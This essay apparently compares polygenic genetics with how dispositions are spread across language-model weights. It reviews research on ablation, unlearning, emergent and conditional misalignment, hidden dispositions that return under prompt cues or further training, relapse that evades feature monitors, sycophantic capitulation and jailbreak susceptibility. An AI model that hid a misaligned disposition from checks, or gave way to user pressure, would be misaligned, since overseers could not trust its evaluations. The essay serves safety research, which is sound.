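Even a small advantage can be misleading. If a study does not measure a causal variant, two nearby variants may together indicate whether a person carries it, and a network will then fit an interaction where there is only one additive effect. Kelemen and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting each variant by its estimated additive effect before giving it to the network.

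The results are good evidence that additive models predict these traits well, but much weaker evidence that genes don't interact. When Kelemen and colleagues simulated traits produced entirely by interactions among four variants, the nonlinear networks were only about 10% better than the linear ones.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a trait rises by one unit only in people who carry both variant A and variant B, and that a share *p* of the population carries each one independently. The best additive model then explains a fraction

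2*p* / (1 + *p*)

of the variation. When *p* is 0.9, that is about 95%. Yet for someone who carries both variants, removing A eliminates the whole effect, removing B does the same, and removing both achieves nothing more. Effects can look almost perfectly additive across a population even when edits to one person's genome would not add at all.

Kelemen and colleagues call the biological dependence functional epistasis and the departure from additivity across a population statistical epistasis. Anyone planning edits needs to know about functional epistasis. Visscher and colleagues modelled interactions as a proportional loss of benefit. If interactions halved the effect of their ten edits, the rate of schizophrenia would fall to about 0.34% instead of 0.1%. They think additivity is a reasonable starting point because genome-wide studies and selective breeding of animals both support it, but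 they warn that harmful interactions involving rare protective variants could have gone undetected.

Making the same edit in cells from different people is a more direct test. *Gene editing in “cell villages” enables exploring disease-relevant mutations* describes an experiment on stem cells from 15 donors with a range of polygenic scores for schizophrenia. The researchers mixed the cells, disabled one or both copies of either *LRP1* or *NRXN1*, two genes associated with the disorder, grew neurons from them, and then identified which donor each cell came from. The edits changed the activity of other genes, and these changes were partly shared by all donors and partly specific to each. For example, genes involved in making cholesterol and transporting neurotransmitters responded differently in different donors.

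The effect of a mutation on a cell can therefore depend on the rest of the genome. Its effect on schizophrenia risk may still be additive, since gene activity in cultured neurons is only distantly related to a diagnosis. Disabling a gene is also a much larger change than swapping one common variant for another, though even a large change can combine additively with common variants, as the 22q11.2 deletion seems to do.

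### Do the effects of ablations add?

Researchers can test additivity in a network by removing components together. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) did this on a large scale in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, mostly with models that classify images. In one of these, a ResNet-50, the components were 22,720 filters, which are small pattern detectors. For each image, the researchers repeatedly switched off a random 5% of the filters and recorded how strongly the model still favoured the correct label. After 100,000 trials, they used regression to give every filter a score, so that the sum of the scores predicted the output.

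This is quite close to what geneticists do, because each trial is like a person with a different set of variants and each score is an average effect across many backgrounds. The sums predicted the results of new random ablations fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.65. When Shah and colleagues instead measured each filter's effect by removing only that filter from the intact model, the correlation was only 0.34. Effects in this network were additive enough to be useful, but ablating filters one at a time was a poor way to estimate those effects.

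*Perturbation Probing* tests whether the effects of ablating individual neurons add up in language models. For pairs of neurons that influence refusal in Qwen3-4B, the effect of ablating both differed from the sum of the separate effects by an average of 2.2%. Ablating the 50 most important neurons together had an effect within 3.7% of the one predicted from their individual contributions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the joint effect exceeded the prediction by 11% for 50 neurons, 22% for 200 and 37% for 1,000.

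The close agreement in Qwen is partly because the neurons lie in the last seven of its 36 layers, where few later components can respond to their removal. The pairwise test also works only for neurons with measurable individual effects. It can't establish whether thousands of contributions would add up if each were too small to detect, which is the case that matters most for the polygenic view.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general result about joint ablation. For two components,

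effect of A and B = effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B.

In a larger set, every group of two or more components can have its own interaction. A set of 26 components has about 67 million possible interactions, and measuring each component separately reveals none of them.

The effects of editing individual heads do not simply add up in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences with the right name. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their outputs on a prompt containing other names lowered the model's preference for the correct name by about 4.7. Doing the same to all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68, because the other 118 heads had been making the damage worse and editing them too partly reversed it. Interactions can also increase the damage within the circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating three of its main heads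 together with eight backups does 1.9 times as much harm as their separate effects would suggest.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show that interactions disappear if the rest of the network responds linearly, and that how large they can be depends on how far the activations move. For any smooth response, halving two small changes roughly halves the effect of each but cuts their interaction to about a quarter. The effects of slight adjustments should therefore add up more reliably than those of complete ablations. This may be one reason the effects of common variants, which usually alter a gene's activity only slightly, look so additive.

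### Four neurons and a collapse

The most extreme failure of additivity comes from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would destroy a model's ability to use language. They added random noise to a passage of text, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them from the top down until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 18 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely options.

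The 21 models that Qin and colleagues tested needed between 3 and 45 neurons. For two models with four critical neurons each, they tried every possible combination.

| Critical neurons silenced | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
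| All four | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |

Prediction loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. In the smaller model, ablating each of the four neurons separately raises the loss by amounts that sum to 0.09. If the effects added up, ablating all four together would give a perplexity of 19.6. Instead, it raises the loss by 11.4, more than 120 times the sum of the separate increases. Testing these neurons one at a time, or even three at a time, would not have revealed this effect.

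The jump is sharp partly because the search stops as soon as one more neuron causes a collapse, which favours sets with a tipping point. The experiment also tested general language ability, not a disposition. Three models with 70 billion or more parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks after losing their critical neurons. An edit like this would end any unwanted behaviour, but only by destroying the model. Still, changes that are harmless individually can be ruinous in combination, so adding up the results of small edits may not predict the result of a large one.

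### When a few edits are enough

A few well-chosen edits can be effective in networks too. Shah and colleagues used their scores to find filters that mattered much more for a target set of images than for others. Ablating eight of the model's 22,720 filters reduced its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy barely changed.

Another of their experiments is closer to removing a disposition. They trained an image classifier on data in which half the aeroplane pictures contained a small blue square. Adding the square to other pictures then misled the model, which classified only 37% of them correctly. Ablating 25 of 2,306 filters raised that figure to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most one percentage point. This was an easy target in one respect, because the researchers knew the trigger and could compare the same pictures with and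 without it.

Choosing a different unit to edit can reduce the number of edits further. Wang removed almost all of GPT-2 small's ability to continue a repeated pattern by ablating a community of attention heads. Wang also combined the couplings of all the model's heads to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream on which the ability depends. Deleting such a subspace removed 82–96% of the ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. An editor who works on the residual stream therefore has only two directions to remove, even though many heads may contribute to the ability.

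The clearest example of a small edit that changes a disposition in a language model comes from *Perturbation Probing*. Qwen3.5-2B abandoned its answer under pressure from the user on 11 of 30 questions. After the researchers ablated 20 neurons, it did so on none. With so few questions, the true rate after ablation could still be as high as about 10%, but the fall is too large to be chance. The edit also made the model less willing to correct a false claim when a user first made it, which a geneticist would recognise as pleiotropy. The same neurons seem to help the model both reconsider its own answers and challenge the user's claims.

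## Whether the disposition is removed or only hidden

We can't tell from Qwen3.5-2B's clean score after 20 neurons were ablated whether its tendency to give in to pressure was gone or had only stopped showing on questions of that kind. The same doubt arises in the liability threshold model. A person with a high genetic risk may stay well in favourable circumstances and fall ill when those circumstances change, because the genetic part of their liability was there all along.

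Suppose a model's log-odds of giving a bad answer are −5, a probability of 0.7%, and harmful training adds 6, which raises the probability to 73%. A developer could bring the probability back to 0.7% by removing the added 6 or by training the model to subtract 6 somewhere else. But if an unfamiliar prompt halves the subtraction, the model repaired that way rises to log-odds of −2, or 12%, while the model with the added 6 removed stays at 0.7%.

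Research on unlearning suggests that developers often hide knowledge when they try to remove it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the display of some knowledge without erasing it. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the material, and calls this an open challenge for large language models.

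### Testing with new prompts

The easiest test is to change the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made the prompt look more like the harmful training data. The rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

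The cue can also be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Benign training worked much better after the insecure code than alongside it. After 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave bad answers 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction, about ten times its rate without the instruction. Each condition had 2,400 answers, so this is roughly ten bad answers compared with one. Mixing benign data with the insecure code can fairly be said to have hidden the disposition. Later benign training seems to have removed most of it, and the evidence that some remains is weak.

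A new prompt can also elicit bad behaviour from a model that never had the disposition, so researchers need to test the same prompt on such a model. Dubiński and colleagues did this in a study of inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, in the hope that the model will not adopt it more generally. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. Afterwards, innocent instructions, such as to be "maximally truth-seeking", brought out misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the misalignment came from the insecure code, not the prompts.

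If no prompt brings the behaviour back, the disposition may be gone, or testers may not have found the right cue. Finding no bad answers in 800 is compatible with a true rate of bad answers of nearly 0.4%, which would matter in a model that answers millions of questions.

### Testing with further training

If the weights behind a disposition are still there, a little further training may be enough to bring it back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, turn this into a definition. If *E*₀ is a model's score on the target material before unlearning, *E*ᵤ its score afterwards and *E*ᵣ its score after brief retraining, forgetting is reversible when

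*E*₀ − *E*ᵤ is large but *E*₀ − *E*ᵣ is close to 0.

In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, unlearning lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the target material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single round of fine-tuning on that material brought accuracy back to about 77%. The researchers found it very hard to make a model permanently forget the target material while keeping its other abilities, and they report just one case that seemed to qualify.

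Methods that do well on ordinary tests can still fail this test. On one set of facts about fictitious authors, *BLADE* (2026) reached a combined score for forgetting and retention of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven rival methods. It still did worse when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten facts.

Testing a model by retraining it on the forgotten material teaches it the material again, so even a model that had truly lost the facts would improve. It is more informative to compare the model with one that never had the facts, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-word probabilities as the oracle in both languages, until almost no difference remained,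 and did the same with a third model that started from random weights.

All three models now behaved nearly alike. With further training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. An experiment with multiplication and division showed the same pattern. Two models can therefore produce almost identical outputs even though their weights retain different information. To show that a disposition has been removed, a comparison with a model that never saw the material must include behaviour after further training.

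This control matters even more for dispositions than for facts. An ordinary model can become broadly misaligned after 6,000 examples of insecure code, so a repaired model that relapses after another 6,000 may have had no remnant of the old disposition. The relapse would suggest a remnant only if it happened faster than the ordinary model became misaligned. A slow relapse is also ambiguous, because the repair may have damaged the model's ability to learn, or the researchers may have chosen poor training settings. Lee and colleagues reduced the risk of poor settings by trying several and reporting the fastest return.

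The speed of change can also depend on an irrelevant feature of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, studied the opposite process, in which good examples repair a misaligned model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples made most of the misalignment disappear, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This seemed to show that emergent misalignment is shallow and easy to reverse permanently.

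However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They don't establish how length produced the effect. Perhaps a few examples are enough to teach a model to write longer answers, and the model that scores them rates longer answers as safer. The study used one base model and 400 answers at each point in training, so it doesn't overturn the other evidence for emergent misalignment. Still, claims about how fast a disposition disappears or returns need to be tested with training sets that differ only in the behaviour of interest.

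### Searching for the internal state

A more direct test is to check whether the internal activity that accompanied the behaviour is still present. Xu and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning, including the main directions along which they vary. After a single round of unlearning, these patterns were largely intact even though the model's scores had fallen. Small changes near the output are enough to produce this result, because they can spoil the answers while leaving earlier layers unchanged.

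But intact patterns do not prove that the target survived. If activations varied equally along 4,096 directions and a disposition depended on one of them, deleting that direction would leave 99.98% of the variation in place, so a general measure of similarity would barely change. Searching for the particular direction is more sensitive, but it works only if researchers have identified the right one. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn in the weights to the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues looked for such a turn and found one in the first phase of training, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour. They found no similar turn in the later phases.

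Finding no trace of a disposition in its original location is also weak evidence that it was removed, because it may now depend on a different internal state. Researchers therefore have to repeat the original search on the edited model. Nadaf did this after a weight edit and again found most of the persona subspace inside the space that the edit was supposed to have removed. The most detailed study of a disposition that moved was an attempt to prevent one from forming.

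### Blocking twenty features during training

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to train a model to give bad financial advice without making it misaligned in general. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder with more than 60,000 features for layer 20 of 32.

They shortlisted features by how much their activity changed in a misaligned model, much as OpenAI's researchers had done with GPT-4o. To make the final list, a feature had to pass two tests. Pushing its activity in the same direction in the original model had to cause misalignment, and reversing the change in the misaligned model had to reduce misalignment. Twenty features passed both.

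During a fresh round of fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processed the same text, and training minimised

loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × average of Σ max(0, *z*ₖ − *z*ₖ⁰)².

Here *z*ₖ is the activity of feature *k* in the model under training, *z*ₖ⁰ is its activity in the frozen copy, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is for features whose activity rises with misalignment. For features whose activity falls, *z*ₖ and *z*ₖ⁰ swap places. The penalty therefore applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction.

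Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A *λ* of 1,000 lowered this to 21%, and a *λ* of 100,000 lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. An intermediate setting gave a better balance, reducing misalignment by 93% and raising incoherence by 2.7 percentage points, averaged over six kinds of harmful training data. The strongest settings in the main experiments reduced misalignment by about 95%. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce it.

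The model also kept about 96% of its tendency to give the bad advice it was trained on. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona subspace during training prevented the narrow behaviour along with the broad one, which raised the worry that a model could not learn one without the other. Evidently a model can learn to give bad financial advice without the general disposition, at least for a while.

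Ustaomeroglu and Qu also varied how many features they blocked. Misalignment fell sharply once they blocked about 13, but blocking only the three features added between 10 and 13 did little. The drop therefore came from blocking enough of the set, not from those three features being especially important.

The protection didn't last when training continued beyond the single pass through the data used in the main experiments. Misalignment gradually came back even under strong penalties, and with a *λ* of 3,000 it reached about 32% after two passes. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features had not returned to their harmful levels. Someone who monitored only those 20 features would have concluded that the model was still safe.

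To find the new route, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the twentieth. Misalignment still returned, so it didn't need changes in those later layers. They then ran the relapsed model, replacing its layer-20 activations for each new word with those of the original model. Misalignment fell to zero, and the answers stayed coherent. The harmful signal was therefore already present by layer 20, but because this test replaces the whole state at that layer, it can't show how many directions carry the signal.

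The researchers repeated the original search on the relapsed model and found 20 features that could also induce and repair misalignment, with about 60% of the average effect of the old ones. When they blocked a larger set of 100 features from both searches, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training. This supports the view that the disposition acts through a shared internal state, but the state has more dimensions than the 20 features covered. As long as training rewards bad advice, it can strengthen any related features that are not blocked.

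### Filtering the training data

Keeping a model from learning something avoids having to find it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed text about potentially dangerous biology. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

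The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not change their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on dangerous topics. Preventing the knowledge from forming therefore gave much more lasting protection here than disrupting the internal states through which a model uses it. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which circuit breaking helped prevent.

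Dispositions respond less well to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies where removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to push into harmful behaviour. They suggest that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require such precision. A model could pick up such a tendency from many sources that a filter would not identify as the cause. A disposition may therefore be more polygenic in its training data than a fact is, whatever its arrangement in the weights.

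Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested dispositions directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models of the same size on different mixtures of text about AI systems. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. They had written training documents to match one set of scenarios and held back a second set to test whether the effects carried over.

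| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing bad ones did, although the added text made up only about 1% of the total. The advantage remained after the usual chatbot training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered data. But its average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45%. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training lowered the score by two points instead of four and kept most of the benefit.

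These are choices between two prepared options, so they may not predict how a model behaves when it writes freely or carries out a task. After chatbot training, the model that had seen extra examples of misaligned AI unexpectedly behaved better than the model trained on unaltered data. Tice and colleagues also report that models trained on good examples still developed emergent misalignment after later training on narrow bad data. A good disposition formed early gives a model a better starting point but doesn't prevent a bad one from forming later.

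### Distilling into a fresh model

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, and the harmful material may be too scattered to label. Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress an ability in an existing model, then trained a new model with random starting weights to reproduce the first model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learned only what those outputs displayed, so most of the suppressed ability did not transfer. In the best cases, the new model relearned the ability almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

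They also tried damaging the old model instead of replacing it. If *θ* stands for all its weights and *N* for random numbers, the damaged weights are

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *α* sets how far the old weights shrink and *β* sets the size of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged model by training it to match its undamaged version. With *α* at 0 nothing changes, and with both settings at 1 the model starts again from random weights. The ability became harder to relearn as *α* rose, and the repair took more computing power. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing power and with labels for only 0.01% of the data.

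The method worked less well in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model that Google had already trained. It slowed the return of potentially dangerous knowledge, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

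Distillation may also remove a disposition less reliably than it removes a language or a type of arithmetic. A general tendency may affect answers on every topic, which would give the new model many chances to copy it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that a trait's internal signal outlasted much of its visible expression across ten generations of models, so a student model could inherit a trait even if its teacher shows no sign of it.

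### Many weights, a shared state or an earlier start

These experiments don't support changing many weights for its own sake. When Lee and colleagues trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one, training could change every weight, yet the model still relearned Korean quickly. Once the outputs match, training has no error left to correct, so whatever remains of the old ability can stay. Starting from new weights works better because the old ones are gone, and partial damage works to the extent that it destroys them.

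Acting on a shared state has produced the largest reduction in a broad disposition for the smallest change. BLOCK-EM constrained 20 features and did little other harm, but it worked only while training remained short. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most unlearning alters the directions along which activations vary most, and that further training readily reverses these changes. Changes to the minor directions were harder to reverse. An edit aimed at the one or two strongest directions may therefore be the easiest to make but also the easiest for further training to reverse.

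The best evidence that something stays absent from a model comes from intervening before the model learns it, but that evidence concerns knowledge rather than dispositions. Early training strongly shifts a model's initial dispositions, but later training can still change them. A developer who knows which fine-tuning data are risky therefore has good reason to constrain the shared state during that training and to search again for new features as it proceeds. For a model that is already misaligned, the most encouraging result came from later training on 10,000 good examples, which reduced misalignment to 0.41% even with the coding cue. Nobody has yet tested whether that model becomes misaligned again faster than an ordinary model becomes misaligned for the first time.

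## Where the genetic comparison holds and where it breaks

The experiments on hidden dispositions changed a model and measured the effect, whereas the evidence that schizophrenia is polygenic comes from comparing people who already differ. A genome-wide association study explains differences between people, while an ablation shows what one network needs to behave as it does. A part can therefore appear important under one method and unimportant under the other.

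### Explaining differences and finding what is needed

In a large association study, the strength of a variant's signal depends on how much of the variation between people it accounts for:

2*p*(1 − *p*)*α*²,

where *p* is the variant's frequency and *α* is its effect per copy. If everyone carries the same version of a vital gene, *p* is 0 or 1 and the signal is zero, however large *α* would be. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay that first appeared in 1974, made the general point. Genetic variance in a trait may be small because the genes have little to do with it, or because nobody varies in the genes that matter most, and the analysis cannot tell which. If two men each lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to divide the wall between them.

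Fetal haemoglobin carries oxygen in babies before birth. *Genetic Polymorphisms Associated with Fetal Hemoglobin (HbF) Levels and F-Cell Numbers* lists 57 genes that association studies have linked to its level and 58 that have experimental support. Only five genes are on both lists. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean a gene tolerates disabling mutations less well, the median was 0.01 for the association list and 1 for the experimental list. Association studies probably missed most of the experimentally supported genes because people hardly vary in them.

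Burden tests, which count the rare disabling mutations in each gene, are the closest thing in human genetics to ablation. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues compared them with ordinary association studies for 209 traits (*Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, 2025). For height, the gene *NPR2* ranked second in the burden tests, but the stretch of genome around it ranked 243rd in the association study. The third-ranked stretch in the association study contains *HHIP*, which had essentially no burden signal. Neither method ranks genes by how much they affect a trait. Selection removes disabling mutations from the most important genes, so burden tests have little data where the effects are largest. Ablation in a neural network doesn't have this limitation, because a researcher can silence any neuron as often as necessary.

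Comparisons between networks can miss shared causes in the same way. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training when language models do worse than chance on a task involving names. The dip appeared in all nine runs, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights, and accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%. Replacing a repeated name in the prompt improved the result every time. Comparing the runs might help explain why accuracy fell to 14.7% in one and only to 36.3% in another, but it could not reveal a cause shared by all nine. Similarly, losing the four neurons together destroys Llama-3.2-1B's command of language, but those neurons would probably not explain why one fine-tuned copy flatters users more than another.

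Counting the thousands of variants behind schizophrenia therefore doesn't show how many parts a healthy brain needs. Similarly, a short list of necessary neurons doesn't show how many weights make two models differ.

### Studying a population of models

A true equivalent of a genetic study would involve training many models that differ in some random way, measuring a disposition in each, and looking for weights that correlate with it. Researchers have done parts of this.

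Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest thing to a twin study in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse 3,212 prompts designed to get round its safety training. Two models from the same pretraining run, which they call twins, had nearly the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text and 0.779 for models from runs on different text.

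The choice of text mattered more for how often a model gave way overall. It accounted for about 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though the margins of error are wide. Which prompts a model fails on therefore depends largely on accidents of its training. Even runs repeated from the same seed, with the same starting weights and order of data, produced models that correlated at only 0.844 with the original and with each other. Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic seem to have been enough to cause this variation. Psychiatric genetics has a parallel in chance events, such as a mutation as the brain's first cells divide, which *A Note From Hyman on the Genetic Complexity of Psychiatric Disorders* calls "developmental bad luck".

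The largest models in this study had a billion parameters, and bigger ones may vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models' next-word predictions become more alike across seeds again late in training, while those of small models never do. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of models, also reports very consistent training across seeds, with a few outliers. But average performance can be stable across seeds even if the individual models have different weak points.

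The experiment by Chang and colleagues divides up the variance without identifying the weights responsible, much as a twin study does without identifying genes. Finding those weights requires positions that mean the same thing in every model, as positions in the human genome roughly do in every person, but separately trained networks don't have them. Exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) found that shuffling neurons in this way weakened the link between similarity in weights and similarity in behaviour, and that aligning the models first generally strengthened it.

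Fine-tuned copies of one base model largely avoid this problem because they start with the same arrangement. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* is the closest existing study to a genome-wide one. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes about 65,000 copies of an image generator, each fine-tuned to draw a different artificial person through changes to about 100,000 numbers. The researchers used labels such as "beard" to find a direction **n** that separated the models with a given attribute from those without it. They then edited a model's numbers *θ* by moving along that direction:

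*θ*′ = *θ* + *α***n**.

The edited model drew much the same person with the attribute changed. After an edit that narrowed the eyes, the faces scored 0.72 for similarity to the original person, compared with 0.52 when the researchers asked for narrow eyes in the prompt. A pattern found by comparing models therefore also worked as a way to change them, which geneticists can rarely test in people. The edit changes many numbers in the model but follows one direction, so the attribute again has many causes if we count numbers and one if we count directions.

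Comparisons within this population also have limits. The base model's frozen weights are the same in every copy, so comparing the copies cannot show which of those weights are needed to draw a face. The causes of differences among the copies may not explain how they differ from another company's model. Schraiber and Edge (2024) describe Lewontin's example of two fields of maize. Within each field, the plants differ only in their genes, but one field has better growing conditions. All the variation within each field is therefore genetic, while the difference between the fields' averages is entirely environmental.

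The best design for studying a disposition would assign training data at random. Family studies in genetics benefit from similar randomness. Because chance determines which of each parent's two copies of a stretch of DNA a child inherits, these studies can separate a variant's effect from that of ancestry (Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial, 2021, *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics*). Researchers in weight-space learning, which *The Reference Matters* (2026) defines as predicting a model's attributes from its weights, already use randomly assigned training data. For example, *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) takes image classifiers, each fine-tuned on 50 categories chosen at random from 100, and tries to recover those categories from the weights. Researchers could similarly train each copy of a chatbot on a random selection of harmful and harmless examples and measure how misaligned it became.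 No published study appears to have done this on a large scale.

It would be expensive. Testing 8 billion weights separately requires a significance threshold of about 6 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05 divided by 8 billion. If a weight explained 0.01% of the differences between models, as an average schizophrenia locus does between people, an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly

(6.87 + 0.84)² / 0.0001 ≈ 595,000 models.

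The first number in brackets comes from the threshold and the second from the 80%. Grouping weights that vary together would reduce the total considerably.

### Units and correlated neighbours

Slate Star Codex argues that genetics turned out to be simple, though not easy, because the genome has about three billion discrete units, each with four possible values. Researchers knew what to measure. A neural network weight, by contrast, can take a vast number of values, so the effect of changing it means little unless we specify the size of the change. Researchers also don't agree on how to group weights into larger parts.

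This contrast is less sharp than it seems, because geneticists also use more than one unit. An ordinary association study ranks variants, while a burden test ranks genes. Spence and colleagues show that a variant can have a narrow effect even when its gene influences many traits, for instance if the variant changes the gene's activity in only one kind of cell. This is one reason the same trait often looks less polygenic in a burden test than in an ordinary association study. In both fields, the number of causes depends on the unit chosen, but geneticists can at least use the DNA letter as a basic unit.

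Both fields also have to separate causes from their companions. People inherit neighbouring variants together, and a harmless variant that has a correlation of *r* with a causal one will show an apparent effect of

*r* × the true effect,

when both are measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the harmless variant accounts for 81% as much variation as the real cause. Brandes and colleagues suggest comparing populations of different ancestry, in which different sets of variants travel together.

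Many of the neurons that predict hallucinations in Gemma 3 4B are closely correlated with other neurons, much as linked genetic variants are with each other. However, the neurons are correlated across inputs to one model, while linked variants are correlated across people. A researcher can break the link between two neurons by silencing only one of them. If that neuron has no causal effect on the output, the output will not change. The test can still mislead, because silencing one of two correlated neurons puts the network in a state it may never reach on its own.

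### Selection and gradient descent

Natural selection and training both produce small effects, but for different reasons. Selection keeps variants with large effects on schizophrenia rare. Hyman cites a study in which men with the disorder had about 20% as many children as their unaffected siblings, which suggests how strong this selection can be. *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (Zhu, Simons and colleagues, 2026) adds that mutations at an unusually large number of sites can affect brain-related traits, and that selection against these mutations is stronger than selection against mutations affecting other traits. Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases do not follow this pattern.

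The model that Spence and colleagues use shows what selection does to the totals. Suppose that a variant affects only one trait. If its effect is large enough for selection to control its frequency, *p*(1 − *p*) is on average proportional to 1/*α*². The variation it accounts for is then proportional to

*α*² × 1/*α*² = 1.

A variant with ten times the effect therefore adds no more to the differences between people.

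Gradient descent has the opposite tendency. It moves influential weights further, so a weight with ten times the influence contributes a hundred times as much to the improvement, or about ten times as much under Adam. This holds only over a short period of training, because gradients change, but it undermines one argument for expecting networks to be as polygenic as schizophrenia. Training can still spread a behaviour across many weights when they have similar influence. But it doesn't remove large effects as natural selection does, so a search for the most influential components is more likely to succeed in a network than in a genome-wide study.

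### When causes act and who can reach them

Many genetic variants probably act while the body is forming. Spence and colleagues suggest that some of the strongest drivers of complex traits alter development. If a variant changed how a fetus's neurons connected, correcting the DNA in an adult's cells would not necessarily reconnect them. A neural network, by contrast, uses its weights every time it runs, so if an old value is restored, the model uses it to compute the next answer.

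In this respect, a trained weight is more like a connection in an adult brain than like a gene. The training data, code and starting weights would together correspond to the genome. Filtering the data before training would then be like editing an embryo's genome, and editing a weight would be like extremely precise brain surgery. This comparison fits well with the large differences between models trained on the same text, since a genome does not determine every detail of a brain either.

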